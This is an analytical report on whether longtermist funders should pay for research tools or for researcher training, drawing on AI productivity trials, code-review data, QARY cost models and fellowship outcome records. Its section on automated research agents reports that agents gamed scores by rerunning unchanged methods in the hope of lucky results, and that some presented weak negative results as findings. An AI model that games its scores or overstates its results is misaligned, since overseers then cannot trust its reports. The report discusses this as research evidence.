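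AI governance researchers use some of the same sources, such as laws and company policies, so a well-kept archive could save them from repeatedly collecting the same documents. Forecasters can share questions and records of past predictions, which keep their value because the answers don't change. Shared resources seem much less promising for global priorities research and agent foundations, because publishing a paper is already a good enough way to share an argument or a proof.

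Biosecurity researchers can use the infrastructure of the life sciences, including the resource centres, so a longtermist funder may only need to pay for what is missing. But open access is riskier here than in the other branches. Furman and Stern mention the potential conflict between national security and academic freedom in bioweapons research. A centre that holds dangerous pathogens has to check who is asking for them, and strict checks would keep out many of the newcomers who made open access valuable elsewhere.

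## Trials and field measurements of AI research assistants

Researchers have tested AI assistants in randomised trials, which they rarely do with other research tools. But most participants were programmers, whose work resembles the engineering side of AI safety research much more than it resembles other longtermist research.

### METR's trials with programmers

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three early experiments in which companies gave a random subset of their developers an assistant that suggested code. Across 4,867 developers, those using it completed about 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 percentage points, and less experienced developers gained more. But task counts can mislead, because a developer can raise the count by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

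Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, dealt with this by fixing the tasks in advance. They work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. The programmers listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. They completed 246 tasks, each taking about two hours. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models of early 2025.

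Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts in economics predicted a saving of 39%, and those in machine learning predicted 38%.

Screen recordings suggest that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects very well, while the AI lacked information about the unwritten conventions of their codebases, which averaged more than a million lines. Becker and colleagues accept that AI might speed up work on small new projects considerably. Writing a new script for each experiment, as some safety researchers do, is probably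 closer to that kind of work.

The 19% figure is out of date because programmers now use much better models. The gap between the effect people perceived and the actual effect is more worrying, because many estimates of AI's benefits, including Cunningham and colleagues', still rely on self-reports.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had cut the time per task by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones. These results correspond to tool multipliers of about 1.22 and 1.04, compared with 0.84 in the first trial. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown, so the trial doesn't clearly show that AI helped.

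METR thinks the results are unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. This had happened to some extent in the first trial too, as a participant explained in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Programmers who worked on something else while an agent ran also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

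The missing people and tasks are probably the ones that AI helps most, so METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the benefit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for them and estimates a speedup of about 20%, using values deliberately chosen to lean high. This suggests that the speedup need not be enormous even when the missing data is accounted for, although the correction depends on guesses about people who didn't take part.

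Survey respondents report much larger gains. In a survey of 349 technical workers, 71 of them researchers, METR (2026) found a median self-reported speedup of three times. The median estimate of how much more valuable AI had made their work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR expected this difference because people use AI to quickly do things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial. METR also examined seven people whose answers implied gains of ten times or more. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the value.

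For someone who spends most of the week writing code, a multiplier between 1.1 and 1.5 seems a reasonable guess for early 2026. The trials can't narrow that range much further, and METR's method gets harder to use as AI improves.

### More code, the same reviewers

Company records cover more people and longer periods than the trials, but the people in them choose when to start using AI. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, slightly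 more than double the 21.2 of early 2025.

Some of that growth may have had other causes. He and colleagues therefore compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change in coworkers' output over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI use multiplied output by 1.46. Only about 12% came when a developer first used AI, and the rest built up with use. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at roughly 14% and 18%, but neither result is statistically secure. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. They also regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was keen on AI and put no limit on spending.

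The pull requests got larger, so developers were not just splitting up their work to hit the target. The gain was 44% in codebases started since 2022 and a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This fits METR's first trial, in which all the projects were mature.

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. Even so, changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merge.

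Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is somewhat reassuring. But customers often report bugs in a commercial product, whereas a bug in an evaluation script may just produce a believable wrong number. Research groups that cut back on human review may not notice such errors for years.

There are signs of the same thing in AI research code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers more than 2,100 public code repositories from AI developers and larger organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that did, although this gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. Among what the paper calls "fleet operators", who presumably run many agents at once, the review rate fell from around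 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the extra code written with AI tools turns into finished software. They used records from more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, and matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved changes to code, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of releases by 30%.

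The pattern is clearest for the agents that work alongside the developer, which increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. Demirer and colleagues also checked four app marketplaces and found that the number of new apps had grown overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. Eastwood's MIT Sloan article, *AI boosts worker productivity*, notes that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because these can't release software directly. The 30% therefore leaves out anything those agents contribute indirectly.

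Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. Their results fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, meaning that AI output and human effort are strong complements. This result supports the assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that research tasks are complements, though the evidence comes from software. At that elasticity, the multiplier formula implies that a tool that did 40% of a researcher's work instantly would at most double their output.

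### AI agents that do the research themselves

An AI agent might replace a researcher for part of a project, rather than just speeding up their work as an assistant does. Two studies from summer 2026 tested this with the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, and got very different results.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to fix ten known kinds of bad behaviour in small AI models, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and obedience to disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score. It then posted the result to a shared forum and tried again.

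The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. If a model starts at 0.6 on a test with a maximum of 1 and reaches 0.7, it has closed a quarter of the gap. Chen and colleagues used three to five tests for each behaviour and combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method that made no improvement on one test scored zero overall. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

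The agents made progress on all ten behaviours. The top method for each also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

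The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Each person had up to eight hours to write down an idea and no chance to test or revise it, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run and a researcher costs $150, but the total costs were similar, at about $960 for five agents working for 48 hours and $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time. The agents tried many more methods for that money, though a person still had to choose and check the tests.

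These are also a laboratory's findings about its own product. Kirchner works at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Chen was on an Anthropic fellowship. Claude also monitored the attempts for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601, mostly cases of agents rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. The code and benchmarks are public, so outsiders can check the main experiment, but they can't easily check a second one, in which Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Opus 4.8. The retrained model had an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model.

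In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions to answer instead of a score to improve. The team came mostly from universities and the UK AI Security Institute. They took the central questions from two unpublished conference papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting when data has changed in ways that could mislead a model. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and further credit for computing. Each unpublished paper's authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

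They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done the engineering almost without help, debugging rented computers and running hundreds of experiments. Most of the researchers surveyed beforehand had not expected this. The agents started with ideas similar to the authors' own, but they dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests and wrote up the negative results as if they were findings. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI credit unspent.

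AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections as the human authors while the agents were still working. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the paper when they should have changed the experiment.

The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them less sympathetic. A rerun of one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed similarly, which makes a fault in the original set-up a less likely explanation. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, so these results could soon be out of date.

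Since the same model succeeded in one study and failed in the other, the type of task probably explains much of the difference. Chen and colleagues' agents could try something, get a numerical result and try again. The agents in the other study had no numerical way to judge whether their question was worth pursuing, or whether a test had failed because the idea was bad or because the test was.

Much of longtermist research is more like the second kind of task. None of these studies randomised access to AI for literature reviews, forecasting or conceptual work, which take up much of the time of longtermist researchers outside technical AI safety. The nearest evidence on literature reviews is that the authors in Kirgis and colleagues' study were impressed by the agents' searches, but the finished papers engaged only shallowly with what the agents had read. One cited 16 works, while the human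 version cited 52. These studies offer only weak clues about forecasting, where predictions may take years to score, and philosophy, where arguments can't be scored that way.

### Cheap labour and scarce judgement

This evidence could mean that AI labour has become so cheap that funders should buy computing and access to models instead of training people. By April 2026, the company that He and colleagues studied was spending $856 per developer per month on its main AI tool, or about $10,300 a year. If the gain of 1.46 times carried over fully to research, a researcher-equivalent would cost about $22,000 a year, compared with $465,000 per discounted research year for a new researcher in the worked example. Even with the 4% time saving for METR's new recruits, the cost would be about $247,000, although the estimate of a 4% saving is also consistent with no benefit.

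So any research group without good AI tools should probably get them before doing anything else. But paying for them is a poor opportunity for most funders, because the tools are easy to buy and most technical groups presumably have them already.

AI also changes the case for building other tools. Suppose an AI assistant has already doubled the speed of the data work in the earlier example, so that it takes up 25% of the researcher's remaining work instead of 40%. A purpose-built tool that doubles the speed again now has a multiplier of 1.14 instead of 1.25, and the break-even field grows from 33 people to 58. But AI should also make the tool cheaper to build, and if the building cost halves, the break-even field falls to 39 people. The two effects roughly cancel only because of the numbers chosen here.

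The evidence could also mean that cheap AI labour makes expert judgement scarcer, because someone has to decide what the agents should work on and whether to believe the results. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, each agent spent less than $1,500 of its AI credit, while grading a paper properly took an expert days. At $150 an hour, two eight-hour days of grading would cost $2,400, and making the agents cheaper would do little to reduce that cost.

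This second reading seems right for most longtermist research at the moment. The first is right where researchers already have good tests of what they want, as with some of the behaviours Chen and colleagues studied. Their finding that human ideas didn't help the agents is important, but people had already defined the problem and selected the tests, which required much of the judgement.

AI may acquire that judgement too. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study spotted real flaws, but the study gave them only bad papers, so it did not test whether they could recognise a good one. Training takes years to produce results, so a funder who expects AI to match senior researchers within two or three years has little reason to start now. Someone who doubts that forecast should value training more than before, provided it produces people who can supervise research.

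That condition rules out much training. Programmes that mainly teach people to implement other people's experiments prepare them for the work agents do best. It would be more useful to teach them to recognise when a negative result comes from a weak test, or when to abandon an approach, since the agents failed at both. These skills may be hard to teach directly. He and colleagues note that code review spreads knowledge as well as catching mistakes, so a team that hands its reviewing to AI may also remove one of the ways juniors learn.

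### What companies will build anyway

Drayton judged a tool by whether the field's needs are distinctive, and AI companies have made that test harder to pass. Predictions about what they will build next rest more on reasoning than on evidence, but the companies have obvious reasons to keep improving anything that many programmers or office workers will pay for, including tools for writing code, cleaning data and searching the literature. Companies have also started to sell more specialised help, such as a service that reviews research papers, for which Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent a $60 credit. These companies will probably overtake a longtermist group that builds its own version of such a product.

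Companies have a stronger commercial reason to test for some AI behaviours than for others. Customers complain when a chatbot invents facts or follows instructions hidden in a web page, so companies would work on these problems without outside money. Few customers will ever notice a model seeking power or hiding its intentions, but laboratories do some work on these behaviours anyway. Chen and colleagues, for example, included power-seeking and deception among their ten behaviours. A funder therefore needs to ask what a laboratory would have released without its money, which is hard for outsiders to find out.

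Secret tests are a stronger candidate for longtermist money. The unseen test in Chen and colleagues' study was informative because the agents had no way to optimise for it. A test loses this advantage once it is public, so someone has to keep writing new ones and keeping them private, preferably someone independent of the companies whose models are tested. Each behaviour also needs more than one test, because agents that trained against a single benchmark found methods that didn't generalise. Writing these tests is slow and takes up scarce experts' time.

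Outside AI safety, the best candidates are resources that AI can use but can't create, such as records of past forecasts, or biosecurity data that only vetted people should see. No large market seems likely to pay for these.

Agents could also ease the problem of small fields, because they too can use shared resources. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum where agents read each other's results, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Removing the shared literature survey cut it from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each comparison rests on a single run, so the sizes of these drops are unreliable. Still, if a shared resource helps agents as well as people, a good dataset or set of tests could have hundreds of users in a field with ten researchers, though those researchers would then have to read what the agents produced.

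## Cost models and outcome records of training programmes

The worked example used an invented cost of $250,000 to train each additional researcher. Published estimates can replace it, but they vary enormously, mainly because there is little good evidence on how many participants would have become researchers anyway.

### The quality-adjusted research year

The most detailed estimates come from two cost models built for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers programmes for school and university students, and *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers events for machine learning professionals. Both measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of research done now by a research scientist at peak productivity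 and of average ability among machine learning researchers. The topic must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop people fooling AI models with specially designed inputs.

The formula is:

QARYs per participant = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (labour × relevance × productivity × discount × retention) dt

The integral adds up a participant's research over the 60 years after the programme starts. Labour is the fraction of a full working year that goes into research. Relevance is how useful CAIS considers the topic compared with adversarial robustness, so a topic ten times as useful scores 10 and an irrelevant one scores 0. Productivity is the person's output relative to their peak, and retention is the chance that they still work in AI. The discount is a weight that falls by 20% a year. Scientist-equivalence is 1 for a research scientist, 10 for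 a professor and 0.1 for an engineer or PhD student. A programme's benefit is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

In the simplest example, a $200,000 programme supports ten undergraduates, who graduate in two years and could then do research until year 60. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, which gives a scientist-equivalence of 0.02. Because of the programme, they work on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant. Without the other adjustments, each student adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. The ten students together add 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million.

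The adjustments greatly change the scores of real programmes. One scheme has a budget of $50,000 for stipends that let undergraduates do safety research. If its students were like those in the simple example, it would score 560 QARYs per $1 million, because it costs little per student. Estimates of the students' career prospects raise the score to 2,600, and estimates of their ability and the relevance of their work raise it to 18,000. Allowing for lower productivity early in a career, people who leave AI and discounting then cuts it to 340.

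Discounting seems to be the main reason for that fall. On its own, it cuts the simple example's score from 58 to 2.9. At 20% a year, even an endless career that starts today is worth about four and a half years of present research, and one that starts in eight years is worth about nine months.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days plus a scholarship for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
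| Summer course in machine learning safety for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Funding a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Funding a research scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a research competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
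| Safety workshop at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Safety social at the same conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The conference events score so well because they are cheap and reach people who already do research. The social cost about $15 a head, so even a very slight change in each guest's later work would produce a very high score. According to the professional post, socials are hard to scale up, so a funder couldn't spend $1 million on them and expect 29,000 QARYs.

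### Guesses and missing costs

Both posts describe their inputs as first-pass guesses, mostly second-hand and made after little thought. The Atlas organisers were too busy to check the inputs for their programme, so the modellers leaned towards optimistic values where they were unsure. Atlas still came last, but the model counts only technical AI safety research, and Atlas had broader aims.

Relevance is the least certain input. According to the student post, the difference between two plausible views of it could change a programme's final impact by a factor of 1,000. The Trojan Detection Challenge was about trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model and can trigger later. Its score depends on a belief that most entrants shifted 2% of their later research to that topic, raising the average relevance of their work from 5.05 to 5.15. The professional post acknowledges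 that asking practitioners for such numbers is not robust, and recommends comparing participants' research records before and after a programme with those of a control group.

The figure for funding a scientist is also strange. It is based on a scientist with ten times the average ability who switches from irrelevant work to a topic with a relevance of 10. Multiplying these gives 100 QARYs for the year, which discounting and productivity reduce to 84. A reader who examined the public code found every ability setting equal to 1 and asked where the tenfold advantage came from. With a scientist of average ability, the score would fall from 170 per $1 million to 17. The undergraduate stipends, whose recipients have roughly average ability in the model, would then look 20 times as good as funding a scientist, rather than twice as good.

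That comparison is also biased in the opposite direction, because the $500,000 for a scientist pays for the research itself, whereas a stipend only encourages a student to go into research, and someone else must then pay their salary for decades. If another longtermist funder pays it, 340 is far too high.

CAIS discounts research by 20% a year, arguing that new areas of machine learning often grow exponentially at first, so early work has more influence. In the student post, it suggests that interpretability might now have 20% more researchers if it had started a year earlier. McAleese's later estimate that technical safety staff grow by 21% a year is close to that figure. CAIS also considers 30% plausible, but accepts that others might expect the most useful safety research to need more advanced models, in which case delay would matter less. In the simple example with only discounting added,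 the score is 7.7 at 10%, 2.9 at 20% and 1.4 at 30%.

The rate hardly affects the ranking of most student programmes, because they produce researchers at about the same time. The exception is the student group, which comes first at very high rates and joint last at very low ones because it includes PhD students, who will soon be doing research. For the same reason, a high rate should favour tools over training if the tools are quick to build.

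### Adding a tool to the model

CAIS did not model a tool. The Trojan Detection Challenge comes closest, since its entrants all worked on the same problem, but the only benefit CAIS modelled was the change in what they worked on.

A tool would mainly affect the productivity term. With N potential users, adoption a and multiplier m, as in the earlier formula, the benefit is:

N·a·(m − 1) × scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (labour × relevance × productivity × discount × retention) dt

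Here the integral runs from the tool's launch until people stop using it. A benchmark could also change the relevance term by drawing people towards a better or worse topic.

The tool in the worked example added 14.6 discounted research years in a field of 100 people, at a cost of $2.25 million. That is 6.5 QARYs per $1 million if its users have average ability and work on topics as relevant as adversarial robustness, or 650 with the tenfold ability and tenfold relevance that CAIS gave its funded scientist. Under those tenfold assumptions, the tool would produce more QARYs per dollar than funding a scientist in any field of more than about 26 people, and more than the undergraduate stipends in any field of more than about 52. If its users had the same tenfold relevance but only average ability, the field would need about 520 people for the tool to beat the stipends, which is most of technical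 AI safety. Matching the workshop would take a field of about 500 even with users ten times as able as average.

So the model can support either option, depending on numbers that nobody has measured. It can also undervalue supporting staff, because an engineer's hour counts for a tenth of a scientist's however much it helps other people. An engineer who raises the output of four researchers by 25% each adds as much as one extra researcher, but would score 0.1.

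### What happened to the participants

Records of what participants did after a programme are better evidence than guesses about what they will do. AI Safety Camp puts people into research teams with a mentor for a few weeks. For its *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Arb Research looked up the careers of 101 people from three past camps. Twenty-one had no relevant publications before the camp but at least one afterwards, not counting their camp project and its follow-ups. After Arb removed those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, eight people (8% of the 101) remained who plausibly moved into AI safety because of the camp.

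Arb assumed that 5–10% of 100 participants a year would become new researchers, and used the organisers' proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 a year. This gives a cost per new researcher of $6,000 to $60,000, with middle estimates of $12,000 and $30,000. The $30,000 estimate isn't especially cautious, because it combines the largest budget with the higher success rate.

A survey of former participants gave a wider range. Four of the 24 who replied called the camp pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If none of the non-respondents started because of the camp, its success rate was 4 in 249, or 1.6%, and a new researcher would cost about $190,000 at the largest budget. Holton and Yagudin, who wrote the assessment, disclose that the organisers commissioned it and that Arb's directors are former participants. The report names one of those directors, Gavin Leech, as a typical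 researcher produced by the camp.

Cutting the cost of training from $250,000 to $30,000 raises the break-even field size in the worked example only from 33 people to 42. If someone else also pays the salary, it rises to about 1,100, roughly the number of people McAleese counted in AI safety in 2025. But someone Arb counts as a new researcher may have published only once and need years of further training, so the $30,000 covers only the first stage.

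MATS works with people who are further along than the camp's participants and spends far more on each. The camp costs $600–3,000 per participant, according to its organisers in the comment thread *Nevertheless, AISC is probably about ~50x cheaper than MATS*. Ryan Kidd, raising money for MATS's 2026 programmes, put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. That now looks low for technical fellows, because MATS's 12-week programme in winter 2027 offers a stipend of $6,400 a month and up to $16,000 a month for computing. A fellow who used the full computing allowance would cost about $62,000 before housing, meals and travel.

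MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists about $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025, mostly from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). MATS supports about 200 fellows a year, so this comes to more than $100,000 per fellow, though some of the money may be for later years. Adding one more fellow may cost less than this average, which includes the pay of permanent staff.

Kidd reported that 80% of MATS alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety and 10% have founded organisations or teams. MATS repeated both figures when advertising its autumn 2026 programme. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a dataset of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes, also found that about 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety. Clay found the fellows through LinkedIn and judged by eye what counted as safety work, so he calls the result directional. He also estimated that about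 4.5% had taken jobs outside the safety teams at leading AI companies, where some may be speeding up AI development.

The 80% of alumni who stayed in the field may include people who would have worked in it without the programmes. Two thirds of the 101 AI Safety Camp participants had later written something about AI or AI safety, yet Arb thought the camp had plausibly redirected only 8% of participants. If the ratio between these two figures were the same at MATS, an additional researcher would cost about $430,000, using Kidd's figure. If half of the alumni still in the field owed their careers to MATS, the cost would be about $100,000. The $250,000 in the worked example corresponds to about a fifth, which seems a reasonable guess.

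The alumni's own accounts are mixed on whether they would have done similar work without the programme. In 2024, MATS surveyed participants from its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) replied. Asked about their publications, 78% said the work possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without the programme. But when MATS asked its winter 2023–24 participants what they might have done instead, 24% chose independent alignment research without a mentor and 21% chose a job at a technology company outside the field. Participants could pick several answers, so these figures can't be added.

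In a 2025 survey of how MATS had helped its alumni, 32 people named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. MATS treats the survey as an upper bound on its impact because engaged alumni were more likely to reply. A better CV or reference helps the person who has it, but it adds research only if the employer would otherwise have hired someone worse or nobody.

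MATS could get much better evidence from its own admissions records. In 2026 about 2,200 people applied for around 120 places, and mentors ranked those who reached the final stage. Candidates just above and just below the cutoff were presumably similar, so comparing their careers a few years later would show roughly how much the programme had helped borderline candidates. The comparison wouldn't show how much MATS helps its strongest fellows, who might have succeeded anyway.

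Courses tend to have less evidence on careers, but there is some evidence from one of them on the value of shared materials. ARENA teaches technical skills for safety research over five weeks, and its curriculum is free online. In TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline*, 19 people who had worked through that curriculum in weekly group sessions put their chance of finishing it alone at 41.8% on average. If they were right, about two in five would have finished with the materials alone, and the rest needed the sessions. Guesses from so few people are weak evidence, but they suggest that a good curriculum lowers the cost of teaching and doesn't remove the need for it.

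### When mentors and jobs are the limit

Extra training places are worth much less if graduates can't find supervisors or jobs. Michael Aird's *What's wrong with the EA-aligned research pipeline?* (2021) described a field with many important open questions, many people who wanted to work on them, and organisations willing to pay for good research. But it lacked the capacity to vet, train and manage the newcomers. Some capable people gave up or never applied, while others kept applying for roles that didn't suit them, which also took up employers' time.

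Aird also thought the field used its senior people inefficiently. They spent time in one-to-one conversations helping newcomers choose questions and find relevant literature. Newcomers who worked alone often chose a poor question or had no clear idea who would use the answer. He expected many senior people to be happy to give a little time, such as a half-hour call or a comment on a shared list of research questions. A comment is more efficient because everyone who later considers that question can read it.

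Aird had done no interviews or surveys for this, and listed that as a weakness. A commenter disputed that vetting was the problem, quoting a grantmaker who saw more need for mentoring and active outreach. Aird replied that other grantmakers had mostly agreed with him. Vetting and mentoring both take senior people's time, so the disagreement matters less than it might seem. In 2025, employers described a shortage of supervisors to MATS Research, which suggests that the general problem outlasted the funding conditions of 2021.

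Suppose 300 trained people compete for 100 research jobs each year, and a funder pays to train another 60. Employers still hire 100 people, but from a larger pool. Even if they could perfectly identify the best candidates, the average ability of those they hire would rise by only about 0.12 standard deviations, assuming ability follows a bell curve. Since employers can't do that, the real gain would be smaller. Arb similarly argues that producing more researchers won't advance the field if funding is what limits it.

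The number of mentors can grow, however. MATS had 20 mentors for 63 participants in winter 2023–24 and about 100 for 120 by summer 2026. This makes a severe shortage unlikely, unless many of the newer mentors have little time. In the 2024 survey, the mentors whom alumni found least useful tended to lack either time or experience. Alumni also learned from more than their mentors, as 82% called their peers a significant or the most valuable part of the programme, compared with 72% for mentorship. Programmes can therefore support more participants per mentor by getting participants to help each other.

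If senior people's time is the limit, the best tools are ones that save it. In 2026 MATS used AI to screen and score applications, and sent only about 600 of the 2,200 applicants on to mentors. At ten minutes per application, mentors would save about 270 hours by not reading the other 1,600. This saving doesn't show whether the AI rejects the right people, and MATS is still evaluating the process. Such a tool wouldn't help with a researcher's data work, so a survey that covered only research hours would not show its value.

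Arb's assessment includes an argument that would favour training in the long run if it is correct. The argument is that a field's output equals the number of researchers multiplied by their effort, their productivity and their fit with projects, and that only the number of researchers can grow without limit. Working hours clearly have a limit, but it is much less obvious that productivity does, given how much computers have already raised it. Over the next few years, the supply of mentors and jobs will probably limit the number of researchers long before productivity reaches any ceiling.

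### Time to independence, and what comes after

None of these records measures how long people take to start working independently. An undergraduate two years from graduation who then spends five years on a PhD takes at least seven years. The short programmes are faster because they mostly take people who have already done part of their training. Of those who answered MATS's 2024 survey, 60% had a master's degree or a PhD. Only 10% said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said one to six months.

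Finishing a fellowship doesn't make someone independent either. In Clay's dataset, 11% of fellows went on to a second fellowship, and the figure was 20% for ERA, one of the nine programmes. In 2024, 29% of the MATS alumni who replied said they were doing independent alignment research, but this may just mean they had no employer. One had been applying for safety jobs for years. The two years assumed in the worked example are plausible but optimistic for someone who starts with a strong technical background.

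A few alumni of training programmes have opened new lines of research and created jobs for other people, which a tool can't do. In the 2024 survey, one respondent wrote that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wouldn't exist without MATS. The founder of Timaeus, which grew out of a new research agenda, thought the agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. If jobs are scarce, one graduate who starts an organisation could matter more than many who compete for existing ones. MATS now has a track for people who want to launch new projects.

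Graduates can also become mentors, which the QARY integral leaves out because it counts only each participant's own research. Giving professors a scientist-equivalence of 10 may partly make up for this. Suppose each new researcher eventually brings in k more who would not have entered otherwise, and who start five years later. If those researchers do the same in turn, and the discount rate is 20%, the first researcher's value rises by a factor of:

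1/(1 − 0.8⁵·k)

The factor is about 1.5 for k = 1 and 2.9 for k = 2. Tools can have successors too, but a tool can't supervise the people who will build them. The benefit from mentoring depends on the same scarce posts, because k is close to zero for a mentor whose students can't find research jobs.

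## The record of tools and datasets built for longtermist research

A training programme can look up what its graduates did next, as Arb did for AI Safety Camp, but someone who builds a free tool often doesn't know who uses it or what they would have done without it. Ozzie Gooen, a software engineer who argued in 2021 that effective altruists should build far more software, has given the most candid account of this work. He spent about seven years building tools for researchers and gave it up as a full-time job in 2026.

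### Gooen's case for ambitious software

In *Ambitious Altruistic Software Engineering Efforts* (2021), Gooen compared altruistic funders to the early finance industry, in which clever people made bets with very little information. Finance later gained specialists, data and software, and Gooen thought altruistic decisions might develop the same way.

His main practical argument is that engineering scales more easily than research. Engineers are more alike than researchers, and they often build systems that other engineers already understand, so a client who knows what it wants can get a rough price in advance. Software is also easier to judge, because its builder can count the users, while the value of a philosophy paper may stay unclear for decades.

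Gooen's best example was Foretold, a forecasting platform. A contractor in Ukraine, hired through an agency, wrote roughly 70% of its code for about $50,000. Gooen believed small and medium-sized agency projects often cost between $60,000 and $400,000, not counting the maintenance that any lasting tool needs.

The Foretold figure depends on cheap labour. The contractor charged $30 an hour, so $50,000 bought about 1,700 hours. At the $150 an hour METR paid experienced programmers in its first trial, the same hours would have cost $250,000, although a better programmer might have needed fewer of them. Gooen doubted that any available programmer within effective altruism would have worked for $30 an hour. He also accepted that skilled engineers are very expensive because they can earn so much elsewhere, and thought large technical projects would cost from $10 million to more than $100 million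 a year.

He also argued that a pool of engineers would be useful in an emergency. Several effective altruism groups tried to help early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and he guessed they could have done much more if they had been better prepared. This is an advantage over training, since a specialist in one line of research is harder to redeploy.

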